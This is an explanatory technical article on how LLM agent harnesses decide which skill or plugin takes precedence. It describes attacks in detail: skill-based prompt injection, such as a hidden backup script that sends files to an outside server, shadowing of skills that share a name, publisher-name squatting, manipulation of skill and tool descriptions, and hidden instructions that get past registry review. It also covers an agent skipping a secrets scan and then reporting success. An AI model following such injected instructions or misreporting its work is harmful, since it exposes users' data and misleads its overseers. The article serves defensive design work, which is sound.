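# Skill and Plugin Precedence in LLM Agents: Keeping Trusted Instructions Above Injected or Altered Ones

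## What are agent skills, and what does precedence mean?

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions that a language model loads when needed for a task. The folder holds a file named SKILL.md and may also hold scripts and documents. Companies write skills so that a model follows their procedures, individual users write them to avoid repeating the same checklist in every conversation, and strangers publish them in online marketplaces. A model may therefore receive conflicting instructions from different authors. Precedence is the rule that determines which of two competing skills or instructions takes effect.

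An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or a file editor. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, assembles the model's input, runs the tool calls it outputs and applies permissions. OpenClaw, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses. A plugin is an installable bundle that can add skills, tools, subagents (secondary agents that take on part of a task) and automatic commands to a harness. In practice, skills and plugins differ little. According to *Extend Claude with skills*, part of Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, adding one small manifest file to a skill folder turns it into a plugin that can include its own subagents and automatic commands.

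Anthropic introduced skills in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), a post dated 16 October, and published the format as an open standard on 18 December. The next day Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, listed Cursor, GitHub, VS Code and several others as adopters and remarked on OpenAI's absence. On 20 December he added that OpenAI had put skills into the Codex documentation. OpenAI later added skills to its Responses API, the interface through which developers run its models (The Decoder, *OpenAI upgrades Responses API with features built specifically for long-running AI agents*). By April 2026 they were also part of its toolkit for building agents (Help Net Security, *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution*, 2026). *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of products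 that use the format at several dozen. It mentions Anthropic's transfer of the standard to a neutral body alongside the December release, but that body, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), announced the contribution only on 22 October 2026.

### The anatomy of a skill

Take an invented company that wants no software to leave the building untested, or with a password still in the files. It issues a skill called release-check to its engineers. The folder looks like this:

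```
release-check/
├── SKILL.md                 instructions (required)
├── scripts/
│   └── scan-secrets.sh      a program the agent can run
└── references/
    └── release-policy.md    a document the agent can read
```

And this is the SKILL.md file, with comments to label its parts:

```markdown
---
# SKILL METADATA: the model sees this from the start
name: release-check
description: Checks a package before publication. Use when
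  the user asks to publish, release or ship a version.
---

<!-- SKILL BODY: the model sees this after invocation -->

Before publishing any version:

1. Run the full test suite. Stop if a test fails.
2. Run scripts/scan-secrets.sh, which looks for passwords
   and keys. Stop if it finds any.
3. For a major version, read references/release-policy.md.
4. Publish only after steps 1 and 2 have succeeded.
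```

The block between the two dashed lines holds the skill metadata, and everything below it is the skill body. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires the metadata to contain a name and a description. The name can have at most 64 characters, all lowercase letters, digits or hyphens, and must match the folder name. The description can have at most 1,024 characters and should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The body has no prescribed form.

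Authors can add a few optional fields: a licence, a note on the software the skill needs, free-form labels, and an experimental list of pre-approved tools the skill may use. None of these fields proves who wrote the skill. An author can type any organisation's name into the free-form labels, and anyone can create a valid skill called release-check by giving its folder that name.

One harness can also ignore a skill file that another accepts. The Agent Skills implementation guide, written for developers who add skill support to a harness, recommends skipping any skill that lacks a description. Claude Code accepts such a skill and uses the first paragraph of the body as its description.

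### Progressive disclosure

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. If a harness loaded every installed skill in full, instructions for unrelated tasks would take up space in that window. Progressive disclosure addresses this by giving the model each skill in stages.

1. When a session starts, the harness searches certain folders for skills. Most harnesses that run on a user's own machine look at least in the current project and in the user's home directory, and some also load skills that an employer manages. The harness then shows the model the name and description of each skill it found, usually in the system prompt, the block of standing instructions that opens the context window.
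2. When a task seems to match a description, the model requests the skill and the full body enters the context window. A user can also invoke a skill directly, in Claude Code by typing a slash and the skill's name.
3. Bundled files stay on disk until the work needs them. The model may open a reference document, or run a script without ever reading the script's code.

Agent Skills puts the metadata at about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and recommends keeping the body under 5,000. Loading only the metadata for twenty installed skills at startup takes up roughly 2,000 tokens, while loading twenty bodies at the recommended limit would take up 100,000.

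Anthropic illustrates the sequence with a skill for PDF files. The context window starts with the system prompt, the metadata of all installed skills and the user's request. The model reads the PDF skill's SKILL.md with a shell command, then opens a second file on filling in forms because the request concerns a form, before starting the task. A bundled script can list the form's fields without loading the script or the PDF into the context window. The release-check skill works similarly. When an engineer asks the agent to publish version 2.4, the model finds the matching description, reads the four steps, and runs the tests and the scan. It doesn't open the policy document because 2.4 is a minor version.

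This staging affects precedence in several ways. The model chooses a skill from its metadata, before reading the body. The skill's author writes that metadata, and most designs put it in the system prompt of every session, including sessions that never use the skill. The body often arrives through a less privileged channel. When the model opens SKILL.md with its ordinary file-reading tool, the instructions come back as tool output, just as web pages and command results do. They then tend to stay in the conversation. The implementation guide from Agent Skills advises developers to protect skill text when the harness trims older parts of a long conversation, because a model that loses the text continues without it and produces no visible error.

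A reviewer who reads only SKILL.md does not see what a bundled script such as scan-secrets.sh does, and neither does a model that runs the script without reading it. Claude Code also lets an author put a shell command in the body of SKILL.md. The harness runs the command and replaces it with its output before the model sees the body, so the model cannot decline to run it.

### Prompt injection and the trouble with skills

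Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that an agent wrongly follows as an instruction. Agents are vulnerable to it because a user's request, a company rule and a paragraph from a website all reach the language model as text in one context window, and the model has to determine which text to follow.

An agent opens a web page to get information, so a sentence on the page that orders it to disregard a safety check stands out. Some defences rely on this. They search incoming data for anything that looks like a command, then remove it or raise an alarm.

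A skill offers no such clue, because it is meant to contain commands. Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025) made this argument in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*, within days of Anthropic's launch. A model typically reads every line of a skill as an instruction, so an attacker doesn't need to disguise an instruction as data, and a filter that looks for instructions in data has nothing to separate. To demonstrate this, they added a step to a skill that Anthropic had published for editing presentations. The step ran a backup script after each edit, and the script sent the presentation to an outside server. A backup is an ordinary step in such a skill, and the agent described the script to the user as a backup. The demonstration depended on a careless user who had not read every file and had told the harness to stop asking for permission.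 Even so, a more careful reader of SKILL.md would have found only a line about backups.

Li and colleagues trace the problem to the skill format by comparing it with two earlier ways of extending a model. ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI ran from 2023 to 2024, gave the model a fixed list of operations, each with defined inputs, and the plugin's provider ran the code on its own servers. The Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's 2024 standard for connecting models to outside tools, also describes operations in a structured form, which keeps a partial boundary between instructions and data. A skill uses prose instead of this structure, so people who cannot program can write one, but software cannot easily check it. Li and colleagues describe skill files as made up entirely of instructions. This is accurate for the body of SKILL.md but somewhat too strong for the whole folder, which may also contain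 templates and lookup tables.

Scanning skills with a second language model only partly helps. Schmotz and colleagues point out that the scanner would have to tell a legitimate action from a nearly identical harmful one, such as sending a file to a colleague and sending it to an outsider. The two instructions may differ only in an address. Even the same line telling the agent to upload a build may be company policy in one copy of release-check and an attempt to steal it in another. To judge such instructions, a scanner or a reader needs to know the text's provenance, meaning who wrote it and who could have altered it since.

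### Four decisions

Suppose now that an engineer at the company clones a repository (copies a project's files from a code-hosting site) that contains its own skill named release-check. The engineer has also installed a skill called release-check-pro from a registry, a marketplace where users find and install skills. While preparing the release, the agent opens a web page on publishing packages that contains an instruction to skip the scan for secrets. The company's security team read and approved the original skill some weeks ago. Four separate decisions now determine whether the agent runs the scan.

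The harness makes the first precedence decision at startup, when it finds two skills with the same name. For example, a company and a repository might each have a skill named release-check. If the harness keeps only one, the other is hidden, which is called shadowing. Harnesses choose between them using a fixed loading order, which differs between platforms. The Agent Skills implementation guide warns that a newly cloned project may be untrustworthy and suggests loading its skills only after the user has marked the folder as trusted.

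The loading order doesn't affect release-check-pro, because its name is different. When the engineer asks to publish version 2.4, the model has both descriptions and must choose between the skills. Most harnesses leave this choice to the model and do no keyword matching of their own, according to the same guide.

Even if the model selects the company's skill and the harness loads the right file, the context window then contains both the skill's instruction to scan and the web page's instruction to skip the scan, and the model has to choose between them. Developers train models to rank instructions by source for such cases, though a skill's place in the ranking is open to dispute. Conflicts can also arise without an attacker. The maintainers of Agent Skills warn authors that narrowly scoped skills force an agent to load several for one task, and their instructions can contradict each other.

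The last decision is whether the release-check that runs today is the one the security team approved. Someone can rewrite the steps in a skill's body or the script beside it without changing the skill's name, folder or description. Li and colleagues criticise the prevailing practice of letting a user's one-time approval of a skill persist. Claude Code watches its skill folders and, according to Anthropic, picks up an edit to SKILL.md within the running session. OpenAI recommends that developers pin skills in production, which means fixing them to exact contents.

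## Which skill loads when two share a name?

The engineer's machine now has two skills called release-check, one from the company and one from the cloned repository. When the engineer types the name, or the model calls it, the harness has to select one of the two files. Most harnesses rank the folders they search for skills and use the copy in the highest-ranked folder.

The table below gives the precedence order for five harnesses. Four of the orders come from the harnesses' documentation: Anthropic's page for Claude Code, OpenClaw's *Skills*, OpenAI's *Agent Skills* for Codex, and Gemini CLI's *Managing Agent Skills* for Google's command-line agent. The order for pi, an open-source coding agent, comes from a bug fix whose working session appears on Traces. The last row gives Agent Skills' advice to developers of new harnesses.

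| Harness | Loading order, highest first | What happens to the other copy |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code | Enterprise, personal, project, bundled | It loses the name. Plugin skills have a prefixed name and load alongside |
| OpenClaw | Workspace, project, personal, managed, Workshop, bundled, extra folders and plugins | It loses the name, and OpenClaw logs the collision |
| Codex | No winner among repository, user, admin and system skills | Both can appear in the skill selector |
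| Gemini CLI | Workspace, user, extension, built-in | It loses the name |
| pi | Command line, project, user, package | pi skips it and prints a message |
| Agent Skills' advice | Project, user | The harness should log a warning |

Bundled skills ship with the harness. OpenClaw's workspace is the folder assigned to an agent, and its project skills are in a subfolder of that workspace. All agents on an installation share the managed skills. Workshop skills are those an agent has written for itself.

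Agent Skills describes project skills overriding user skills with the same name as the "universal convention" among existing harnesses. But Claude Code gives user skills priority, and Codex doesn't prioritize either. Codex shows the model each skill's file path, so the model can tell two copies apart, but the model or the user must choose between them.

Harnesses also differ in what counts as the same name. Claude Code's order applies to skills whose folders share a name. OpenClaw uses the name in the skill's metadata and searches up to six folders deep, so a folder called notes can hold a skill named release-check. Someone who checked a repository by reading its folder names would miss that skill.

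### Most specific against most trusted

These orders reflect two principles. Under "most specific wins", the copy closest to the current work overrides more general ones, so a project's skill overrides a user's, and a user's overrides one that came with the software. Under "most trusted wins", the copy from the party with the most authority loads, so an employer's skill overrides an employee's, and an employee's overrides a stranger's.

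The pi bug shows why users want the first. According to the bug report, also on Traces, a user had written a skill called web-fetch, and a package from npm, the public index of JavaScript code, contained another skill with that name. pi kept whichever skill it loaded first, and it loaded packages first, so it skipped the user's file. pi's maintainer worked through the report with a coding agent and asked it whether the user's copy should win. The agent answered that a package supplies defaults, and that someone who wants to change one skill should be able to put a same-named file in their own folder without maintaining a separate version of the whole package. Otherwise, it said, they have to exclude the package's skill in the settings and then supply their own. It added that git, npm and VS Code layer their settings in the same way. The maintainer agreed and told it to go ahead.

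This argument works well for preferences but is weaker for a repository that a stranger wrote, as two of the agent's own precedents show. Cloning a Git repository doesn't copy its local configuration file, so the repository's author can't use that file to change settings on another person's machine. VS Code restricts what an unfamiliar folder can do until the user says they trust it. In the pi session, the agent treats the project at the top of the order as the user's own and doesn't consider a hostile one.

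The argument for "most trusted wins" is that release-check is a company rule. If any project can replace the skill by adding a file of the same name, any project can drop the scan without the company's agreement. Even without an attacker, a team might copy the skill into its repository, delete a slow step and forget about it. Under Claude Code's order, the enterprise copy loads instead of the team's for as long as it is installed. The drawback is that teams with a good reason to release differently have to ask the company for a change or write a skill under another name.

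Claude Code applies this principle only to the top of its order. Anthropic treats its bundled skills as defaults that skills from any higher level, including the project, can replace. For example, a project skill named code-review replaces the bundled command of that name. If the repository has a skill named verify when a session starts, Claude Code's standard commit instructions also tell the model to run it before each commit, except for changes to documentation or tests. The bundled verify skill doesn't trigger that instruction. This is convenient for a team that has recorded how to test its own software, but it also means a stranger can get the model to run a skill from their repository before commits by naming it verify.

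The first principle suits preferences, and the second suits requirements. A loading order can't distinguish preferences from requirements, because it depends only on which folder each skill is in, and the Agent Skills format has no field that marks a skill as a requirement.

### Running release-check through both orders

Suppose there are three copies of the skill. The company's copy has all four steps. The engineer's personal copy keeps the scan for secrets and adds a step for updating the list of changes. The repository's copy has no scan. In Claude Code, the company installs its copy in the enterprise location. OpenClaw has no such location, so the company uses the managed folder instead. Which copy OpenClaw loads depends on whether the repository is the agent's assigned workspace or only the folder where one session runs.

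| Copies present | Claude Code loads | OpenClaw loads, repository as workspace | OpenClaw loads, session only runs there |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Company, personal, repository | Company's | Repository's | Personal |
| Personal, repository | Personal | Repository's | Personal |
| Repository only | Repository's | Repository's | Repository's |

Removing the company's managed copy changes nothing in OpenClaw, because it never took effect there. Even without the repository's copy, the engineer's personal copy would outrank it. In Claude Code, only the engineer's personal copy then keeps the repository's from loading. An engineer without a personal copy gets the release process with no scan, under the same name. Gemini CLI loads the repository's copy in every row, and Codex lists all the copies it finds.

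How a company delivers a skill can matter as much as the order of precedence. Of the three routes, only the enterprise location puts the company's skill above a repository skill with the same name. An organisation can also provide skills through its employees' claude.ai accounts, and Claude Code downloads these when an employee signs in. A downloaded skill loses its short name to any other skill or command that uses it. If the repository has its own release-check, typing /release-check runs the repository's copy, and the company's runs only as /anthropic-skills:release-check. If the company ships the skill as a plugin instead, its copy likewise needs a prefix, and the repository's keeps the short name.

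This problem is worse in OpenClaw. By default, its install command puts skills from ClawHub, the public registry, into the workspace's skills folder, which has the highest rank. A stranger's release-check installed this way overrides the company's managed copy, whereas the same file inside a plugin would rank last. An allowlist, which lists the skills an agent may use, does not help because OpenClaw matches its entries by name. A list that permits release-check therefore permits whichever copy takes precedence. By default, OpenClaw also looks up a skill's settings by name, including any key for an outside service, so that copy receives these too.

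### Who can write to the workspace

The danger of giving workspace skills priority depends on who can write to the workspace. If only the person who runs the agent can, the workspace is the most trusted folder on the machine and giving it priority is harmless. It becomes a problem when the workspace is a cloned repository, a folder shared with colleagues, or a place where the agent saves files after reading web pages.

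OpenClaw's current rules partly reflect this. When a session runs in a folder other than the agent's assigned workspace, skills from that folder rank below every skill already in the catalogue. A repository's skills get the top rank only if someone selects that repository as the agent's workspace.

Two flaws in OpenClaw let plugins from an untrusted workspace take precedence over built-in ones. OSV's *CVE-2026-41295* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes the first, which involved plugins for channels, the connections between an agent and a messaging service. A plugin in a cloned workspace could claim a built-in channel's identifier, and OpenClaw would run that plugin when the user set up or logged in to the real channel. The entry rates the flaw at 8.5 out of 10. According to the advisory as reproduced by GCVE (2026), version 2026.4.2 addressed the flaw by ignoring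 untrusted workspace plugins during setup. But lookups in the setup catalogue could still find a workspace plugin before the bundled one, according to an advisory listed by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. Version 2026.4.10 excluded the workspace from those lookups.

Both flaws involved plugins, which can run code as soon as the harness loads them, whereas a skill's written instructions have to go through the model first. The repair also applies to skills. OpenClaw's developers kept the workspace's general rank but excluded the workspace from the search for one sensitive operation. A harness could also exclude the workspace when it searches for a few skills that a company marks as mandatory.

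### Dependency confusion

Software packages had this problem before skills did. In 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan described an attack he called dependency confusion. Companies often build software from both public packages and private ones on internal servers. Some installation tools, given only a package's name, looked in both places and took the copy with the higher version number. Birsan collected the names of private packages from files that companies had exposed, then published packages under those names in the public indexes. His packages only reported where they had run. They ran inside more than 35 organisations, including Apple and Microsoft, without anyone there mistyping a name or choosing to trust him.

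The same conditions arise for skills whenever one name can come from several sources. Suppose the company's setup script looks up "release-check" in both an internal collection and a public registry. If the script picks the newest version, anyone who publishes a release-check with a high enough version number can supply the company's release procedure. The pi bug was similar but accidental. An outside package used an ordinary name, and because of the loading order, its version loaded instead of the user's.

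The risk arises mainly during installation and updates, because at startup harnesses mostly read folders already on the machine. OpenClaw gives agents a tool that searches installed skills but not ClawHub.

When installing a skill, OpenClaw users can specify its source in the reference. A ClawHub skill is written as @owner/name, and skills from Git repositories or from skills.sh, another index, have their own prefixes. This removes the ambiguity that Birsan exploited, provided that people write the full reference. OpenClaw's verification command still accepts a bare name if the skill is already installed or the name is unambiguous. An unambiguous name can still lead to the wrong skill. If the company keeps its release-check skill private, the only release-check on ClawHub may be a stranger's.

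### Squatting on a publisher's name

Once a reference includes an owner, its safety depends on who controls the owner's name. Suppose the company is Harrow and has never opened a ClawHub account. If the registry gives owner names to whoever asks first, a stranger can register harrow and publish @harrow/release-check. An engineer who follows the advice to check the full reference will see the name they expected. This attack, called publisher-name squatting, can fool people careful enough to catch a bare-name collision, because the skill appears to come from Harrow.

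OpenClaw recommends owner-qualified references because they avoid confusion between publishers. Two accounts can't both be @harrow, but confirming that the account belongs to the actual company takes a further check, for example against a web domain that the company controls. ClawHub's other safeguards don't confirm this. Its security scans examine a skill's contents, and the verification command checks an installed skill against the version and registry that OpenClaw recorded at installation, so it doesn't help if the engineer chose the wrong publisher to begin with. Harrow can protect itself by registering its name early, even if it never publishes anything, and by telling engineers the exact reference to install. If an owner name later lapses or changes hands, its link to the company is in doubt again.

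### Remedies

Namespaces stop one skill from silently replacing another by giving each source its own prefix. Claude Code uses them for plugins and for skills from claude.ai accounts, and OpenClaw adds a prefix when a skill from a connected machine has the same name as a local one. To protect the prefix itself, Claude Code reserves anthropic-skills and won't load an ordinary skill folder that uses it. When it compares a claude.ai skill's name with others, it ignores differences in case, spacing and invisible characters. A name with a look-alike letter from another alphabet still counts as different, so the user has to notice a label in a menu to tell the two skills apart. A namespace also leaves both skills available, and the model may choose between them based on their descriptions, so it doesn't ensure that anyone uses the company's copy.

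Collision warnings are easy to add, and the pi case suggests that they work when someone is watching. pi's message showed the paths of both web-fetch files and marked the one it had skipped, and the user quoted the message in their report. OpenClaw's messages are less suited to the release-check case. OpenClaw issues a warning when a workspace skill overrides a bundled one, but only an informational message when it overrides a managed one, although a company would put its rules in the managed folder. It also doesn't repeat a message while the colliding files stay the same. This keeps the log readable, but an engineer who missed the first message may not get another. If an agent runs unattended overnight, it may be after the release before anyone sees a warning.

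A stricter harness could refuse to load either copy when two differ. But if the skill is required, as release-check is, anyone who can add a differing copy to the repository could disable the original, and the agent might publish without following any procedure. Refusal makes sense if the harness also stops the task, or if it rejects only the copy from the less trusted source.

The better fix for mandatory skills is to give each name one fixed source. The company would declare that release-check comes from one folder or one publisher, and the harness would ignore every other copy. If the approved copy were missing, the harness would report an error, so removing the enterprise copy would no longer cause the repository's copy to load. Existing tools already do parts of this. On a shared OpenClaw server, personal library skills have fixed identities and revisions, so two owners can use the same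 name without a clash. Codex lets a user disable a skill by its file path, which identifies a single copy. Claude Code's managed settings can restrict skills to plugin sources. The drawback is that someone has to maintain the list, and a team that wants its own variant has to give it a new name. That work is reasonable for a few mandatory skills but excessive for a folder of personal checklists.

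Trust prompts act earlier, by blocking a repository's skills until the user approves them. Claude Code requires the user to accept a trust dialog before it loads a project's skill folder as a plugin. Gemini CLI asks when a user installs a skill from a remote address and each time the agent tries to activate one. Users see a prompt about a whole folder before they have read much of it, and those who cloned the project to work on it have an obvious reason to accept. Asking at each activation is better timed, though people who see the same prompt all day tend to stop reading it. An activation prompt also helps against shadowing only if it shows where the copy came from. Otherwise, an engineer asked whether to activate release-check will agree, since that is the skill they wanted. The loading order still applies after that, and in Gemini CLI the repository's copy overrides the one in the engineer's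 home folder.

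## How does an agent choose between skills with different names?

The harness's loading order only settles clashes between skills with the same name, so release-check and release-check-pro both reach the model. When the engineer asks the agent to publish version 2.4, the list of skills might include these two entries:

```
release-check: Checks a package before publication. Use when
  the user asks to publish, release or ship a version.
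release-check-pro: Publishes packages to npm. Runs the tests,
  sets the version number and updates the changelog.
```

The model calls whichever skill seems to fit the request best, and the harness loads only that skill's body. Nothing in either entry shows that one skill is company policy and the other was written by a stranger. The file paths that Codex adds don't indicate which source the model should prefer either.

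The stranger may not have written anything deceptive. Release-check-pro's description mentions npm and version numbers, so it can look like the better match for a request to publish a version. If the agent picks it and its body has no scan for secrets, the company loses the scan because someone else wrote a fuller description.

Computers usually settle this kind of choice with a setting, such as the default program for opening PDF files. *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026) contrasts such defaults and routing rules with skill selection, which depends on how well a request matches a skill's description. The agent then runs the chosen skill with little further checking of why the model picked it. A participant in the OpenAI community forum thread *How do you handle overlapping Codex skills in larger skill catalogs?* summed up the problem as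 "semantic similarity looks like authority".

Harnesses also shorten the list to save space. Claude Code limits all skill descriptions together to 1% of the model's context window. When they exceed that limit, according to Anthropic, the harness keeps every name but drops descriptions, starting with the skills the user invokes least. For an engineer who publishes once a month, Claude could have only the name release-check to match against a request. Anthropic advises authors whose skills Claude overlooks to add words that users would naturally say, and it offers a plugin that tests a description on sample requests and proposes edits. A competing publisher can use the same methods to tune its own skill's description.

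### Three tests on ClawHub skills

*Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026) tested whether editing only a skill's SKILL.md file could help it rank higher in a registry search, be chosen by a model, and pass a registry's review. The study used 100 skills downloaded from ClawHub, the 20 top-listed ones in each of five categories such as email and travel.

The selection test is the closest to the release-check case. For each skill, the researchers made four altered copies, each with one sentence added to the description. The sentence exaggerated the skill's abilities, told the agent to prefer that skill, or claimed that it was well maintained or trustworthy. An agent running on the Hermes harness then chose between the original and one altered copy for five realistic requests per skill. There were 2,000 trials for each of four models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B.

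On average, the models chose the altered copy in 77.6% of trials, about three and a half times as often as the original. All four chose it more than half the time, and Gemma and Qwen did so in over 80% of trials. The most effective changes were exaggerating the skill's abilities and appealing directly to the agent.

Saha and colleagues compare this figure with 50%, the rate for a random choice between two skills. But a model may favour one of two candidates even when their descriptions are identical. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, an earlier study with two of the same authors, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 pairs of identical tools. The model used the first tool correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B never used the second correctly.

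That study corrected for the bias by running every pair in both orders. Saha and colleagues do not describe swapping the order or testing two unaltered copies. In the examples they print, the altered skill also has "-pro" added to its name, and it comes first in the only list of candidates shown. Some of the gap between 50% and 77.6% may therefore come from the name or the position. The added sentence very probably matters, since the tool study found a large effect after correcting for order, but the 77.6% figure does not isolate its effect.

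The search test concerns an earlier step, when a person or an agent looks for a skill to install. Many registries convert the query and each skill's text into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and rank skills by how close their embeddings are to the query's. The researchers used trial and error to choose about 20 tokens, roughly 1% of the average skill file's length, and appended them to a skill file to bring it closer to a query such as "travel". With OpenAI's embedding model, the altered file outscored the original in 86% of cases.

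Altered skills also reached the top ten in 80% of cases, but each competed with only 20 skills from its category, so an average skill would reach the top ten about half the time. The top-three result is better evidence, because altered skills ranked that high in 56% of cases, compared with roughly 15% by chance. Text tuned on a different embedding model reached the top three in only 14% to 24% of cases.

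ClawHub also counts downloads, so the researchers built a ranking formula that includes them. An altered skill with an average number of downloads still beat the baseline 74% of the time. In a separate test on newly published skills, altered versions with no downloads won 94% of comparisons at launch and 40% an hour later.

For the review test, the researchers added malicious instructions to clean skills and ran them through their own copy of ClawHub's checks. The checks flagged every plainly worded instruction but rated about a third only "suspicious", and ClawHub's policy leaves suspicious skills available with a warning. When the researchers disguised the instructions in four different ways, between 36.5% and 100% avoided being blocked, depending on the method.

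Saha and colleagues ran the three tests separately, so they didn't measure how often a harmful skill would pass review, rank well in search and then be selected by the agent. Search ranking matters less than selection for a private skill like release-check, because the company's skill isn't on ClawHub and the ranking only affects which stranger's skill the engineer installs alongside it.

### Earlier attacks on tool selection

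Researchers had found the same weakness in tools before Anthropic released skills. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server offers tools to an agent, and the model chooses among them by name and description, much as it chooses a skill.

*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studies agents with too many tools to list at once. In these agents, software first retrieves a handful of tools whose descriptions resemble the request, and the model then picks one. The paper's attack, ToolHijacker, plants a tool whose description has one part that resembles likely requests, so that the software retrieves it, and another that leads the model to pick it. The attacker can tune the text on a replica built with other models, without access to the target system.

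GPT-4o picked a planted tool over 199 ordinary ones for 96.43% of requests. In a smaller test, removing the persuasive part of its description cut the success rate from 99% to 5%, although the software still retrieved the tool every time. A description that bluntly ordered the agent to choose the tool worked for only 4% of requests, mainly because it had nothing to do with the task and the software seldom retrieved it.

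The provider of a paid MCP server earns more when models choose it over rivals, so even a provider whose server does its job honestly has a motive to influence that choice. In *MPMA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with six servers that did the same thing, one of which they manipulated. An even split would give each server 16.67% of requests. When the manipulated server's description began with a boast, models chose it for every request in almost all settings. When the advertising was subtler, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it for 91.88% of requests, but GPT-4o chose it for only 22.19%.

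Advertising in a server's description can also backfire. When six of eight servers used manipulated descriptions, the DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini models all chose a server with a plain description, and their outputs cited a preference for the most straightforward tool. Wang and colleagues tested this only with servers that tell the time, so the result may not hold for other kinds.

The tool study by Faghih and colleagues is the closest earlier work to the skill-selection test. They added one sentence to a tool's description, praising the tool and urging the model to use it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the otherwise identical original in 10.5%. The effect of an edit also depended on the model. For example, mentioning a well-known company made GPT-4.1 noticeably more likely to use a tool but had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-7B.

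By 2026, lists of threats routinely included this. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, calls it preference manipulation and counts descriptions packed with common search terms as an example. A publisher can also crowd out competing tools. *ToolFlood* (2026) reports a test in which an attacker's tools filled all five retrieved places for 89.4% of requests. GPT-4o declined to choose any tool only 7% of the time. A harness that lists every installed skill avoids that problem, but one that searches a large catalogue may not.

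Most of these experiments used models that their developers have since replaced, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The skill-selection test included two newer models, GPT-5 and Gemma-4-31B, and both still favoured the altered copies. This is some evidence that the weakness persisted in newer models, but OpenAI has released several more since GPT-5.

### How one description can affect another tool

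A tool's description can attract requests to that tool, and it can also change how the model uses other tools, because the model reads all the descriptions together before it calls anything. A harmful description may therefore work even if its own tool never runs. *ToolTweak* (2025) credits Beurer-Kellner and Fischer with demonstrating this kind of influence between tools for MCP servers in 2025. They showed that instructions in one tool's description could alter the behaviour of other tools and expose private messages.

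*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested related attacks on newer models with WebMCP, which lets web pages offer tools to agents. In one, a malicious tool's description presented the tool as a required step before a legitimate one. In another, the researchers buried an instruction in a description of about 1,200 words, padded with language about compliance. The long description worked in 35% of runs with GPT-5.4 and 72% with a Gemini model. A Claude model completed the legitimate task in all 40 runs without calling the malicious tool. With only 40 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%, but the gap between models is large. The researchers suggest that the padding may have made Claude less likely to follow the instruction, while Gemini treated it as a sign of authority.

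Skill metadata sits in the context window in the same way, so release-check-pro could affect release-check without replacing it. Its description might include a claim that the older skill is out of date, or that every release must start with the newer one. The claim would reach the model even in sessions where the agent never uses release-check-pro.

When the engineer asks to publish version 2.4, the model may call release-check, which runs the scan. If it calls release-check-pro instead, the agent can publish without a scan and report success, and the engineer may not notice which skill it used. The model may also call both and then have to reconcile two procedures. The 77.6% figure doesn't predict how often each outcome would happen, because the skills in that experiment did the same job, unlike these two.

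### Ways to protect the company's skill

The simplest protection is to let only the user start a skill. Claude Code has a metadata field for this, which Anthropic recommends for deployments and other actions with side effects. When the field is set, the harness removes the skill's description from the model's context. If the model calls the skill anyway, the harness blocks the call and tells the model not to reproduce the steps another way.

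The company should restrict release-check-pro rather than release-check. If release-check were marked like this, release-check-pro would be the only candidate visible to the model when an engineer made an ordinary request to publish. Claude Code's settings can restrict a skill without a change to its file, but they don't cover skills from plugins. Engineers who want a restricted skill have to remember its name and type it. Claude Code also won't run a skill with the metadata field when a scheduled task calls it, so the field doesn't suit overnight work.

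Another approach is to declare which skill owns each kind of task. In the forum thread, Codex users propose that each skill list the tasks it owns, the tasks it should not handle and the skills it passes work to. A router would choose one owner for each task and record why it rejected the others. If an automated build failed, for example, the router would choose a skill for build failures over a general GitHub skill. One user had built a prototype from written instructions, but Codex has no built-in feature for this.

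The proposal was meant to reduce clutter, and it needs a change before it can protect against a hostile publisher. If publishers declare which tasks their skills own, the publisher of release-check-pro can claim releases too. The users' preference for the narrowest matching skill could even help it, since a skill for npm releases is narrower than one for releases in general. The company would have to keep the list of owners itself, and the harness would have to apply it, because the model still makes the decision if the router is only a set of instructions. Someone must also update the list as teams add and remove skills, since the forum users had already found that fixed priority lists go out of date. The record of rejected skills is useful even without the rest of the proposal, because it would show the engineer that the agent had chosen release-check-pro instead.

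Allowlists work better here than they do against shadowing. A list that permits only release-check excludes release-check-pro, because the names differ. Claude Code supports rules that allow or deny particular skills. Denying only release-check-pro is weaker, since a publisher can upload the same skill under another name. With an allowlist, every new skill needs approval, and engineers who experiment a lot will find that tiresome. The list also doesn't help the model choose if the company approves both skills.

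A harness could instead rewrite descriptions before the model sees them. Results from Faghih and colleagues across ten models suggest that it would need to remove praise and appeals to the model, and that smoothing the style would achieve little. A tool described in a more professional tone had a usage rate of 46.6%, against 44.0% for the original, while one described with assertive claims had a rate of 81.8%, against 7.3% for the original.

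Subtle advertising is harder to remove. When Wang and colleagues asked five models to flag suspicious descriptions, the models flagged at most 5% of the polished advertisements, compared with 10% of the unaltered descriptions. A rewriter also can't verify that a skill runs the tests it mentions, and if the rewriter is a language model, the publisher can address instructions to it. Rewriting would also take some control from honest authors over when their skills run. Adding usage examples also made models favour a tool, and a strict rewriter might cut those too. Claude Code has a cruder setting that lists a skill by name alone, which removes the publisher's claims along with most of what the model needs to recognise a suitable task.

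When two skills fit a request, the harness could also break the tie by choosing the one from the more trusted source, such as the employer's managed folder. It should identify the source from its own installation records, not from the skill's metadata. For release-check, this would extend the "most trusted wins" rule from skills with the same name to skills for the same task.

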